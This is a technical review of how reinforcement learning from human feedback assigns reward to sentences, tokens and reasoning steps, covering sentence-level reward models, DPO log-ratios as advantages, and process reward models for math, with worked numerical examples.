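Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* that people assess an essay piece by piece, usually one sentence at a time. Because a full stop can also appear in a decimal or a line of code, they use a separate segmentation model to find the sentence boundaries and insert a marker at each one.

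The network produces a score $v_i$ after sentence $i$, having read the prompt and everything up to that point. The reward for the sentence is the change in this score, $v_i - v_{i-1}$, where $v_0$ is the score for the prompt alone. Böhm and colleagues had rewarded their second summariser in the same way in 2019, using a model trained only on complete summaries. Qiu and colleagues instead put the differences into the training loss, combined as

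$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(v_i - v_{i-1}), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n} e^{q \cdot k_j}}.$$

Here $q$ is a vector computed from the whole response, and $k_i$ is a vector computed from the text up to sentence $i$. The better the two match, the more the sentence counts. Transformers use the same mechanism, called attention, to weight earlier tokens.

Unequal weights are essential. Suppose the scores are 0.2 for the prompt and 1.1, 1.0 and 1.3 after three sentences, so the sentence rewards are 0.9, −0.1 and 0.3. If every sentence in both responses had a weight of 1, the rewards would add up to 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. The scores in the middle would cancel, and so would the prompt's score in the comparison with another response. As Qiu and colleagues point out, the result would be an ordinary response-level model. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the total can be rearranged as

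$$f = 0.2\,v_3 + 0.1\,v_2 + 0.1\,v_1 - 0.4\,v_0 = 0.39,$$

so the loss now also trains the scores of the unfinished response.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter sentence-level model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with AI-generated preferences. They tested it on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The model was on average 2.7% more accurate than a response-level model with the same data and settings. Its largest lead was on reasoning, where it beat both the response-level model and a token-level model by more than 4%.

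The evidence for the attention weights is mixed. In a version without the boundary markers, policies trained with attention weights beat the response-level baseline in 54.9% of comparisons. A plain average of the scores after each sentence did better, at 57.6%. Adjusting for length reversed the order, with 52.2% for attention and 49.8% for the average.

### Why comparisons leave the split open

All these methods assign a reward to each part of a response, but choices between whole responses can't show whether the assignment is right. Take any function $\Phi$ of the text so far, set it to zero once the response is finished, and change the reward for each token to

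$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, starting with the prompt $x$. When the rewards are added up, every value of $\Phi$ in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r'_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - \Phi(x).$$

Both responses in a comparison have the same prompt, so $\Phi(x)$ cancels too. The predicted probability and the loss stay the same for every possible pair of responses.

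For example, suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the two responses are "It's Canberra" and "It's Sydney". Let $\Phi$ be 1 after the prompt, 5 after "It's", −2 after "It's Canberra" and 3 after "It's Sydney".

| Token | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's | 0 | 5 − 1 | 4 |
| Canberra | 1 | −2 − 5 | −6 |
| end token | 0 | 0 + 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | 1 | | 0 |
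| It's | 0 | 5 − 1 | 4 |
| Sydney | −1 | 3 − 5 | −3 |
| end token | 0 | 0 − 3 | −3 |
| **Total** | −1 | | −2 |

The right answer's total reward is 2 higher under both sets of rewards, so its probability of being preferred is 0.88 in each case. The best policy is also the same if PPO maximises the undiscounted total. But under the new rewards, "Canberra" has a lower reward than "Sydney", so a method that trains each token only on its own reward, as Yang and colleagues' did for classification prompts, would learn the wrong answer.

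Each text prefix contains its whole history, so $\Phi$ can take a separate value for each one. A suitable $\Phi$ can therefore turn any split of the reward into any other with the same total. For example, it can move the entire reward to the last token, as in InstructGPT. Averaging rewards instead of summing them leaves much the same freedom to redistribute them, provided $\Phi$ is also zero at the prompt.

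The same change would alter the predictions for clips of robots, because it would add $\Phi$ at a clip's last state minus $\Phi$ at its first, and two clips usually start and end in different states. A clip can also start or end between a robot's crouch and its leap, which helps to separate the rewards for the two movements, but a complete response is never cut between two of its tokens.

In practice, the network determines how a response's total reward is split. Its weights are shared, so a phrase that appears in many preferred responses tends to get a high reward in new ones too. It scores each token using only the text up to that point. Limits on the outputs, regularisation and the choice of unit also favour some splits over others. These influences may produce sensible rewards, but the comparisons don't guarantee it.

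Yin and colleagues give examples of token-level rewards going wrong. In one, a response repeats the same sentences about earthquakes, and their token-level model still gives high rewards to parts of the repetitions, while their passage-level model gives them consistently low ones. A token-level model also highlights odd fragments of words. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* that token rewards often vary 10 to 100 times as much as whole-response rewards, though they trained their reward model partly on labelled reasoning steps.

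Li and colleagues describe the choice of unit as a trade-off between two errors. If a response has $K$ units and every token in unit $k$ gets the same reward $u_k$, the total error is

$$K c^2 + \sum_{k} \sum_{t \text{ in unit } k} (u_k - r_t)^2.$$

Here $c$ is the size of the random noise and $r_t$ is a token's true reward. Small units increase the first term because there are more of them, and large units increase the second because they group good and bad tokens together. This helps explain why passages might work better than either tokens or whole responses. But it assumes that each token has a true reward, which choices between whole responses can't reveal.

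### Whether denser rewards train better

The usual argument for these methods is that a policy learns faster when it gets feedback throughout a response. A test of this would keep the reward model and total reward fixed and change only when the policy receives the reward. Most of the comparisons, however, also change the reward model.

| Finer reward compared with | Same reward model? | Result |
|---|---|---|
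| Yang and colleagues: a whole-response model, on CNN/DailyMail | No | Average ROUGE of 32.6 against 31.7 |
| Yin and colleagues: a whole-response model | No | 31.05% against 27.05% on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| Yin and colleagues: the passage model's average, paid at the end | Yes | 31.05% against 27.15% on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| Qiu and colleagues: a whole-response model | No | Wins 58.5%, or 51.4% adjusted for length |
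| Qiu and colleagues: the sentence model's total, paid at the end | Yes | Wins 55.8%, or 53.4% adjusted for length |

In the comparisons with a different reward model, a policy might have done better because its reward was more accurate rather than denser. This is a real possibility for the sentence-level model, which was 2.7% more accurate on RewardBench. It also did better when Qiu and colleagues used it to pick the best of 32 responses. There it gave each response only one score, so the density of the rewards could not matter.

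Yin and colleagues' test keeps the reward model fixed but still changes the total reward being maximised. The policy with passage rewards maximised the sum of the rescaled rewards, while the other maximised their average. Since rescaling alone moved the AlpacaEval score by more than 11 points, the gain of about 4 points may not come from the denser rewards.

Qiu and colleagues' last comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of when rewards arrive. In the earlier example, the weighted rewards for three sentences are 0.36, −0.03 and 0.06. If the total of 0.39 arrives at the end, every token trains on 0.39 (ignoring the KL penalty). If each reward arrives with its sentence, tokens in the first sentence still train on 0.39, but those in the second train on 0.03 and those in the third on 0.06, so later sentences no longer get credit for a good opening. The two versions are not quite equivalent,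 because the weights depend on the finished response, so a later sentence can change how much an earlier one counts.

The 55.8% win rate suggests a modest benefit from timing. With 805 test prompts, two equally good policies would usually score within about 3.5 points of 50%. The raw figure is outside that range, but the length-adjusted one is just inside it, and the adjusted 51.4% against the response-level model is also inside. All the training runs used one random seed, so the differences could also reflect luck in training. The benefit might be smaller with PPO, because its value network already helps divide credit, whereas the algorithm used here, REINFORCE++, estimated advantages without one.

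Frequent rewards can also do harm if the underlying scores are poor. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a policy after each sentence with the change in an ordinary response-level model's score, it lost 76.5% of comparisons to the policy trained with the sentence-level model.

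## Scores for tokens from models trained on whole responses

Yang, Yin, Qiu and their colleagues changed the reward model's loss to get rewards for parts of a response. An ordinary response-level reward model already outputs a number at every token, but its training loss uses only the last one. Several groups have tried to get token scores from such a model, or from the policy itself, without collecting new labels.

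### Differences between successive outputs

Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *R3HF*, reward each token with the change it causes in the reward model's output. If $m_t$ is the output after token $t$ and $m_0$ is the output after the prompt alone, the reward for token $t$ is $m_t - m_{t-1}$. Böhm and colleagues applied the same subtraction to sentences in 2019. For example, if someone asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse and the policy answers "Yes he did", the reward for "did" is the output after "Yes he did" minus the output after "Yes he".

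| Text so far | Output | Reward for the newest token |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −0.3 | |
| Yes | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Yes he | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Yes he did | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Yes he did, end token | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The four rewards add up to 0.8 − (−0.3) = 1.1, the final score minus the prompt's score, because the outputs in between cancel. The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, so the best policy is the same as if the end token received the whole 0.8.

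Any benefit must therefore come from easier learning. PPO's surprise at a token, its reward plus the change in the value network's estimate $V$, becomes

$$\delta_t = (m_t - m_{t-1}) + V_{t+1} - V_t = (m_t + V_{t+1}) - (m_{t-1} + V_t).$$

PPO would compute the same surprises as it does with R3HF if it used a single reward at the end of the response and added the reward model's outputs to the value network's estimates. R3HF therefore gives the value network an initial estimate to correct. Stiennon and colleagues had already provided one in 2020 by initializing the value network with the reward model's weights.

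The reported gains from token rewards are large. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on questions from the Nectar dataset and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the supervised model it started from. PPO with token rewards won 59.5% of comparisons and lost 20.5%. PPO with one reward at the end of each response won 37.5% and lost 38.0%, which is no improvement over the supervised model by this measure. The average reward-model score rose from −0.65 to 3.90 with token rewards but only to 1.12 without them. The same policy is optimal under both reward schemes, so the ordinary PPO run was probably far from finished or badly tuned, and a stronger baseline might have narrowed the gap.

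Li and colleagues interpret each difference as the token's contribution to the score. The differences add up to the correct total whatever the model outputs at the intermediate tokens, so the correct total is no evidence for this interpretation. A test would have the policy finish many responses from the prompt alone and many from the prompt followed by "Yes". If the second group's average score isn't about 0.9 higher, 0.9 does not measure what "Yes" contributed.

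There is good reason to expect reward models trained only on whole responses to fail on unfinished ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model can minimise the comparison loss on complete responses while giving unfinished ones arbitrary scores. For example, it could output 0 at every token except the last. They study a method that leaves the language model unchanged and uses reward-model scores to choose each next token. With that reward model, the method would have no effect until the final token. They propose cutting both responses in a comparison to the same length and training on these openings too, labelled by which complete response won. With enough data, the scores of two openings would then predict which one belongs to the winning response.

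### Dividing the final score by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the final score among the tokens instead of using the reward model's intermediate outputs. When a transformer computes its output at the last token, it gives each token an attention weight, which determines how much that token's representation contributes. Chan and colleagues average these weights over the attention heads in the reward model's last layer and rescale them to add up to 1 over the response. Each token's reward is its weight times the final score. If the four tokens of "Yes he did" have weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, a final score of 0.8 gives them rewards of 0.40, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.16.

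Each response's total reward is unchanged, so the best policy is too. But PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onwards, because it assumes later tokens can't affect earlier rewards. Here they can, because each reward is a share of the final score. If the last token had a weight of 0.2, and a better choice of token raised the score by 1 without changing the weights, its reward would rise by only 0.2 and earlier tokens would get the other 0.8.

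The experiments are cleaner than most tests of denser rewards because Chan and colleagues kept the reward model, the total reward and the PPO settings fixed and changed only how the reward was spread over the response. They also included a control that divided the score equally among the tokens. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task | All at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
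|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (GPT-J, 6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single replies (OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

For single replies, equal shares brought most of the improvement, although they contain no information about which tokens matter. For film reviews, equal shares did worse than a single reward at the end and attention shares did better, so the attention weights helped there. When the researchers forced reviews to be 140 to 160 tokens long, runs with a single reward often collapsed, while runs with either kind of shares stayed stable. The researchers had not searched for settings that might have prevented the collapses. In a test judged by a language model, replies from the attention-trained policy won 69% of comparisons with those from the ordinary one.

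The shares used as token rewards can't all be accurate measures of contribution, because attention weights are never negative and so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. A false statement in an otherwise good answer therefore earns a positive reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that methods for explaining a network's output could detect negative contributions, but with much more computation.

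### Training the outputs in the middle

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tries to make the outputs in the middle meaningful. Nikulkov describes them as noise in a standard reward model, whose training discards them. The proposed method, temporally coherent reward modelling, adds two terms to the comparison loss for each response of $T$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (m_t - \bar m_T)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} (m_{t-1} - \bar m_t)^2.$$

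A bar marks a number that training treats as fixed. The first term pulls every output towards the final score, and the second pulls it towards the next output. The complete loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(m^w_T - m^l_T) + 0.01\,L_{\text{lookahead}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{smooth}},$$

with the last two terms summed over the chosen and the rejected response. The bars are there to stop the final score from moving towards the earlier guesses. Nikulkov reports that accuracy on complete responses fell faster without them, though the paper's tables show the reverse at most settings.

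#### Why the outputs should be values

Suppose three training responses share an opening, and their final scores are 2, 1 and −3. The network has to give the same output after that opening in all three, because its output depends only on the text so far. The lookahead term is lowest when that output is 0, the mean of the three scores, because the mean of a set of numbers has the smallest average squared distance from them. In general, the best output is the expected final score given the text so far. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, this expected score is by definition the value of that text.

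Researchers train value networks in two standard ways. *Monte Carlo* training fits each estimate to the eventual return, and *temporal difference* training fits it to the next estimate. The two added terms have these forms, with the reward model's own final score as the return. The expectation is over the continuations in the training data, so the outputs estimate values for whoever wrote those responses, not for the policy that PPO will train.

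#### Half a response

Nikulkov trained models on a public set of 80,000 preference pairs, holding out a tenth for testing. One test was whether a model could pick the better response after reading only the first half of each.

| Base model | Complete responses, standard | Complete, new loss | First halves, standard | First halves, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
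| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 89.7% | 50.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |

The standard models were close to guessing on first halves, as Rashid and colleagues' proof would allow. The new loss greatly improved accuracy on first halves for all but the smallest models, with almost no loss of accuracy on complete responses. Most of the improvement seems to come from the lookahead term. In separate tests with Llama, the lookahead term alone raised accuracy on first halves to 77.9%, compared with 61.1% for the smoothness term alone. But at a hundred times its normal weight, the lookahead term reduced accuracy on complete responses to 72.8%.

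In one example, the task is to list the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response gives 10 instead of 8. The new model's score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers because the later numbers are correct, while the standard model's score jumps around throughout.

The outputs also helped find mistakes in mathematics. ProcessBench tests whether a model can detect the first wrong step in a worked solution. A model trained with the new loss, on solutions labelled only by their final answers, had an average F1 score of 44.9. Attention shares from the same model scored 24.7, so shares that speed up training don't necessarily identify errors. The best model trained on labelled steps scored 78.3. Training data mattered as much as the loss, since the same method scored only 23.7 when trained on the general preference pairs.

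#### Checking the value claim

Nikulkov also directly tested the central claim that an output is the expected final score. If it is, the remaining error (the final score minus the output) should not correlate with the output. The correlation was positive, meaning that responses that looked good partway through tended to end up even better than predicted, and those that looked bad tended to end up even worse. Nikulkov therefore concludes that the outputs only approximate the expected final score.

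A model that estimates values could replace PPO's value network. When one frozen model served as both the reward model and the value network, peak memory per GPU fell from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes and the time per training step fell from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds. Scores from a separate reward model stayed about the same. A comparison using a language-model judge also showed no clear difference in quality, with the new system's responses winning on 33.7% of prompts and the ordinary system's on 34.3%. However, the version in that comparison trained a small add-on to estimate values, so it kept the memory saving but not the time saving.

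This is a weak test of whether the values are accurate. Nikulkov set PPO's $\lambda$ to 1, which makes a token's advantage the final score minus the value estimate before that token. An inaccurate estimate then adds noise to the updates but doesn't change their average direction. With a lower $\lambda$, inaccurate estimates would do more harm.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy with the comparison loss, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor PPO. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which rearranges to $r(x, y) = \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\rho(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $\rho$ is again the reference model. Substituting this for the score in the Bradley–Terry formula cancels $Z(x)$, since both responses have the same prompt.

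The remaining log-ratio is a sum over tokens. With $s_t$ for the prompt and the tokens before $y_t$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^w_t \mid s^w_t)}{\rho(y^w_t \mid s^w_t)} - \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^l_t \mid s^l_t)}{\rho(y^l_t \mid s^l_t)}\right).$$

This loss has the same form as the 2017 loss for clips, with a token's log-ratio in place of a step's reward. The DPO paper derives it for whole responses, as a bandit problem. Rafailov and colleagues derive it again token by token and find that the terms in the sum are advantages.

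#### Why the terms are advantages

Under a KL penalty, the value of an unfinished response takes into account both the reward still to come and the cost of moving away from $\rho$:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \rho(a \mid s)\, e^{(r(s, a) + V(s'))/\beta},$$

where $s'$ is the text after token $a$. The best policy multiplies each token's reference probability by $e^{(r + V(s') - V(s))/\beta}$. Taking logarithms gives

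$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\rho(a \mid s)} = r(s, a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

The right-hand side has the form of the optimal advantage in the regret model, but with a value that includes the KL penalty.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and every response has two words. The reference model starts with "It's" or "I" equally often. After "It's" it writes "Canberra" or "Sydney" equally often, and after "I" it always writes "dunno". The correct answer gets a reward of 2, the others get 0, and $\beta$ is 1.

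| Word | Reward | Value before | Value after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's | 0 | 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.48 |
| Canberra | 2 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Sydney | 0 | 1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| I | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| dunno | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"It's" gets no reward, but its log-ratio is positive because it makes the correct answer possible. "Canberra" gets a reward of 2 but has a log-ratio of only 0.57, since a good answer was already likely after "It's". The log-ratios in each response add up to its reward minus the prompt's value, 0.95, which cancels when two responses to the prompt are compared.

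Unlike the advantages in the regret model, a log-ratio can be positive, because the value also reflects the worse words $\rho$ would write. But the log-ratios can't all be positive, since the probabilities of the possible next words add up to 1. The policy writes "It's" 81% of the time instead of 50%, so it has to write "I" less often.

This limit also prevents reward from being moved from one token to another, as it can be when token rewards are summed. In DPO, the scores of all complete responses determine the best policy, and that policy determines each token's log-ratio. We still can't learn from the comparisons how much reward a person would have given each word, if people reward individual words at all. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward, but only up to a redistribution that leaves the best policy and the preferences unchanged.

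#### Evidence from trained policies

Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries and examined its log-ratios. One post describes a job applicant who asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. In a correct summary of the post, the researchers changed the offer to $250,000 and the position to management. The log-ratios changed at the incorrect words and hardly changed elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues present this as qualitative evidence and call for a larger study.

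If the reward comes only at the end, the log-ratios up to any point add up to the current value minus the prompt's value, so they should predict which of two half-finished responses will turn out better. In a larger comparison by Nikulkov, models trained with a DPO-style loss predicted this with 74% to 80% accuracy, though their loss used only complete responses. On complete responses, they were 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate than ordinary reward models of the same size.

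A token can have a negative log-ratio without being bad. Averaged over tokens sampled from the reference model, the log-ratio is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho, \pi)$, which is negative whenever the two models differ. For the first word in the example, the average is (0.48 − 0.95)/2 = −0.24. Engineers often train the reference model on the preferred responses first, so DPO tends to make even those responses less likely. Rafailov and colleagues observed this on the Reddit summaries, although the gap between preferred and rejected responses kept growing.

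The log-ratios can also guide a search for better responses. Since they include the value of what follows, searching for the most probable continuation under a perfectly trained DPO policy is the same as searching for the highest reward and future value, minus the KL penalty. Keeping the five most promising unfinished summaries at each step, instead of one, raised win rates by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, which Rafailov and colleagues see as a sign of over-optimisation.

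The same paper proves that every language model is the best policy for *some* token-level reward, so its log-ratios are always advantages for some reward. An experiment could test whether they are advantages for what people want. The reference model would finish many responses from the prompt alone and many from the prompt followed by "It's", and people would score them. For each group, one would then compute $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is a response's score. If the difference between the two results is not close to 0.48, the policy has learned something other than what people want.

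### Giving some tokens more weight

DPO multiplies every token's log-ratio by the same $\beta$. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary DPO policy, then use its token scores $\hat r_t$ to weight the tokens in a second round of training. A token's weight is $1 + \alpha \hat r_t$ in the preferred response and $1 - \alpha \hat r_t$ in the rejected one. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, a token with a score of 0.4 has a weight of 1.2 in a preferred response and 0.8 in a rejected one.

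Zhu and colleagues expect this to lower the probability of a bad token in a preferred response. But they require all weights to be positive, so the loss still pushes that token's probability up, only less strongly.

The weights also stop the normalising terms, one for each unfinished text, from cancelling between the two responses, as DPO requires. Zhu and colleagues drop these terms, arguing that they don't depend on the policy being trained and so don't change the direction of improvement for a given pair. But dropping them does change the direction over a whole dataset, because they affect how strongly each pair counts. If a pair's log-ratios give a gap of 1 and the missing terms add 2, the exact loss would scale the pair's gradient by 0.05 and the simplified loss would scale it by 0.27. The new loss is therefore better understood as a practical way to weight tokens than as a model of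 how people choose.

It does work well in practice. In four settings with models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, it beat DPO in 11 of 12 comparisons of win rates:

| Model and source of labels | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, TGDPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, TGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7% | 43.9% | 30.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 42.5% | 36.2% | 40.5% |
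| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6% | 35.8% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 43.0% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

The exception was on a third benchmark, MT-Bench, where DPO's win rate was 46.3% and TGDPO's was 45.0% with Llama 3 8B and ArmoRM labels. PairRM and ArmoRM are existing models that ranked the responses in place of people. TGDPO also did better when the researchers trained longer, until the loss stopped falling. DPO's AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 41.7% to 30.7%, while TGDPO's was 43.9%.

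Zhu and colleagues treat the first policy's scores as rewards that mark good and bad tokens, although Rafailov and colleagues' derivation makes them advantages. When Zhu and colleagues took token scores from a much weaker DPO policy, which won only 34.8% on AlpacaEval, the second round still reached 42.8%. They call this robustness, but the weights might also help for some reason unrelated to which tokens are good. Shuffling the scores among the tokens of each response would test this, because gains that survived could not depend on which tokens got which scores.

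### A comparison at every token

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, change the preference model itself. In DPO, one Bradley–Terry comparison covers two whole responses, even if its score is a sum over tokens. Nguyen and colleagues assume a separate comparison at each position $t$:

$$P(y^w_t \succ y^l_t) = \sigma\big(S(s^w_t, y^w_t) - S(s^l_t, y^l_t)\big).$$

No one labels individual tokens, so each token of the preferred response counts as preferred to the token at the same position in the rejected one. If "It's Canberra" is preferred to "I dunno", then "It's" counts as preferred to "I", and "Canberra" to "dunno".

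They offer two choices of $S$. The first is the expected return if the reference model writes everything after the token, and the second is the token's advantage under the reference model. In the example, the expected return is 1 for "It's", because half of its continuations earn 2, and 0 for "I".

After the first token, the two words being compared usually follow different texts, so the values of those texts don't cancel. With expected returns as the score, the best policy satisfies

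$$\frac{\pi^*(y^w_t \mid s^w_t)}{\pi^*(y^l_t \mid s^l_t)} = \frac{\rho(y^w_t \mid s^w_t)}{\rho(y^l_t \mid s^l_t)} \left(\frac{P(y^w_t \succ y^l_t)}{P(y^l_t \succ y^w_t)}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{Z(s^l_t)}{Z(s^w_t)}.$$

The last fraction corrects for how good the opening already was. For "Canberra" against "dunno" it is 0.24, because "It's" had already made a good response likely, and that effect should not be counted in the score for "Canberra". A small added network estimates $\log Z$ for each unfinished response. Training then fits the policy's probability ratios to the ones this equation requires, using a family of losses that includes DPO's logistic loss.

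Nguyen and colleagues report that their method gives better alignment, steadier training and more varied output than earlier methods that work on whole responses or tokens. Their benchmarks cover instruction following, helpfulness and harmlessness, and summarisation.

They describe their policy as optimal at every token, but in a narrower sense than in DPO. Their score assumes that the reference model will write the rest of the response, so it doesn't count the policy's own improvements at later tokens. In the example, their best policy starts with "It's" 73% of the time, compared with 81% for the best policy under DPO's objective.

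The token-level model can also conflict with Bradley–Terry choices between whole responses. "It's Canberra" would beat "I dunno" 88% of the time and "It's Sydney" would beat it 50% of the time, so a response starting with "It's" would win 69% on average. The token-level formula gives "It's" a 73% chance of beating "I". The gap is small here but grows when an opening can lead to either very good or very bad responses. One could check the assumption on real data by having the reference model finish many pairs of openings, asking people to compare the results, and seeing whether the openings win as often as the formula predicts.

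## Process rewards for steps of reasoning

The token and passage scores described so far come from judgements of whole responses. Worked solutions to mathematics problems allow more direct labels, because a person can check each line and a program can check the final answer. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, and an *outcome reward model* scores the whole solution. Researchers usually train both to classify steps or solutions as right or wrong, without the Bradley–Terry model.

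### A prediction after every token

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. For every training problem, a fine-tuned GPT-3 model wrote 100 solutions, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. A second model, the *verifier*, learned to predict the mark. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With 6-billion-parameter models, this system did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer.

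Cobbe and colleagues compared two verifiers. One made a single prediction after the last token, while the other predicted the finished solution's mark after every token. Under their squared-error loss, the best prediction after any opening is the average mark of the solutions that begin that way. They therefore describe the second verifier as a "token-level value function". Nikulkov's lookahead term later used the same idea, with a reward model's final score in place of the mark.

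The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up better, while the last-token verifier overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that predicting throughout a solution encourages the network to assess the reasoning instead of memorising answers. But the last-token verifier reached a similar level once they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so much of the token-level verifier's advantage was probably that it overfitted less. Choosing among more than 400 solutions made results worse, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution with a high score.

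Replacing the squared error with the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, made a negligible difference. For a label $c$ of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) and a network output $z$, cross-entropy is

$$-c \log \sigma(z) - (1 - c) \log\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big).$$

For a right solution this loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$, which is the comparison loss against an imaginary solution whose score is always zero. That zero fixes the level of the scores, which comparisons leave open. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change any comparison, but it would make a classifier label every solution right. Scores for different problems are therefore on one scale, because "right" means the same thing for each problem, while there is no such standard for a good poem. Askell and colleagues had also found in 2021 that comparisons gave little or no advantage when the outcome was binary.

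Most process reward models use classification too, according to *FreePRM* (2025), which mentions PQM and OVM as exceptions. PQM uses a comparative loss to rank steps by their value. OVM predicts the value of an unfinished solution with a squared-error loss, much as Cobbe and colleagues did.

### People mark the steps

A solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model has to work out how many face masks someone uses every two days. The model finds that he uses six a day, states that "there are 2 days in a day", and correctly answers 12. A program that checks only the answer would accept this solution.

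Researchers at DeepMind trained two reward models that both made a prediction after every step. The outcome model was trained on labels for whether the solution's final answer was right, and the process model on labels for whether all the steps so far were correct. People supplied the process labels by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Every step before that mistake counted as correct, and every step from there on as incorrect.

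The table shows results for models first trained to imitate human-written solutions. Reasoning error is the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step.

| Further training | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| None | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| None | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
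| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | Outcome model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with the outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with the process model | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Choosing solutions with either reward model greatly reduced reasoning errors, and it hardly mattered which one. The differences between the two models' error rates are far smaller than the disagreement between raters. For example, the 3.5% error rate would be 0.5% if both raters had to find an error and 6.5% if one was enough.

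The outcome model seems to have learned to check steps without any step labels. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

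Their summary gives 12.4% as the lowest reasoning error for any model trained directly on checked answers, but the table above includes one with 3.7%. The model with 12.4% started from a few worked examples in its prompt instead of training on human-written solutions. So whether training on checked answers leads to bad reasoning depends on where the model starts and how the system chooses its final solution.

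In 2023, a team at OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels for single steps. The problems came from MATH, which is harder than GSM8K. This time process labels clearly beat outcome labels, and the model trained with them solved 78% of a representative subset of MATH. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the results differed because GSM8K solutions have fewer steps, so one label for a whole solution may be enough.

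### Labels from sampled completions

Marking steps by hand is expensive, especially when the mathematics is advanced. Wang and colleagues instead defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which a program can estimate. A 7-billion-parameter model, the *completer*, continued each partial solution eight times, and the program checked the answers. The *soft* label is the fraction of answers that were correct, and the *hard* label is 1 if any were correct and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight are correct, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

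The soft label estimates the value of the partial solution under the completer, while the hard label is closer to a test of whether success is possible. The regret model and Kim and colleagues' variant differ similarly, since the regret model scores an opening by its best continuation and the variant scores it by its likely one.

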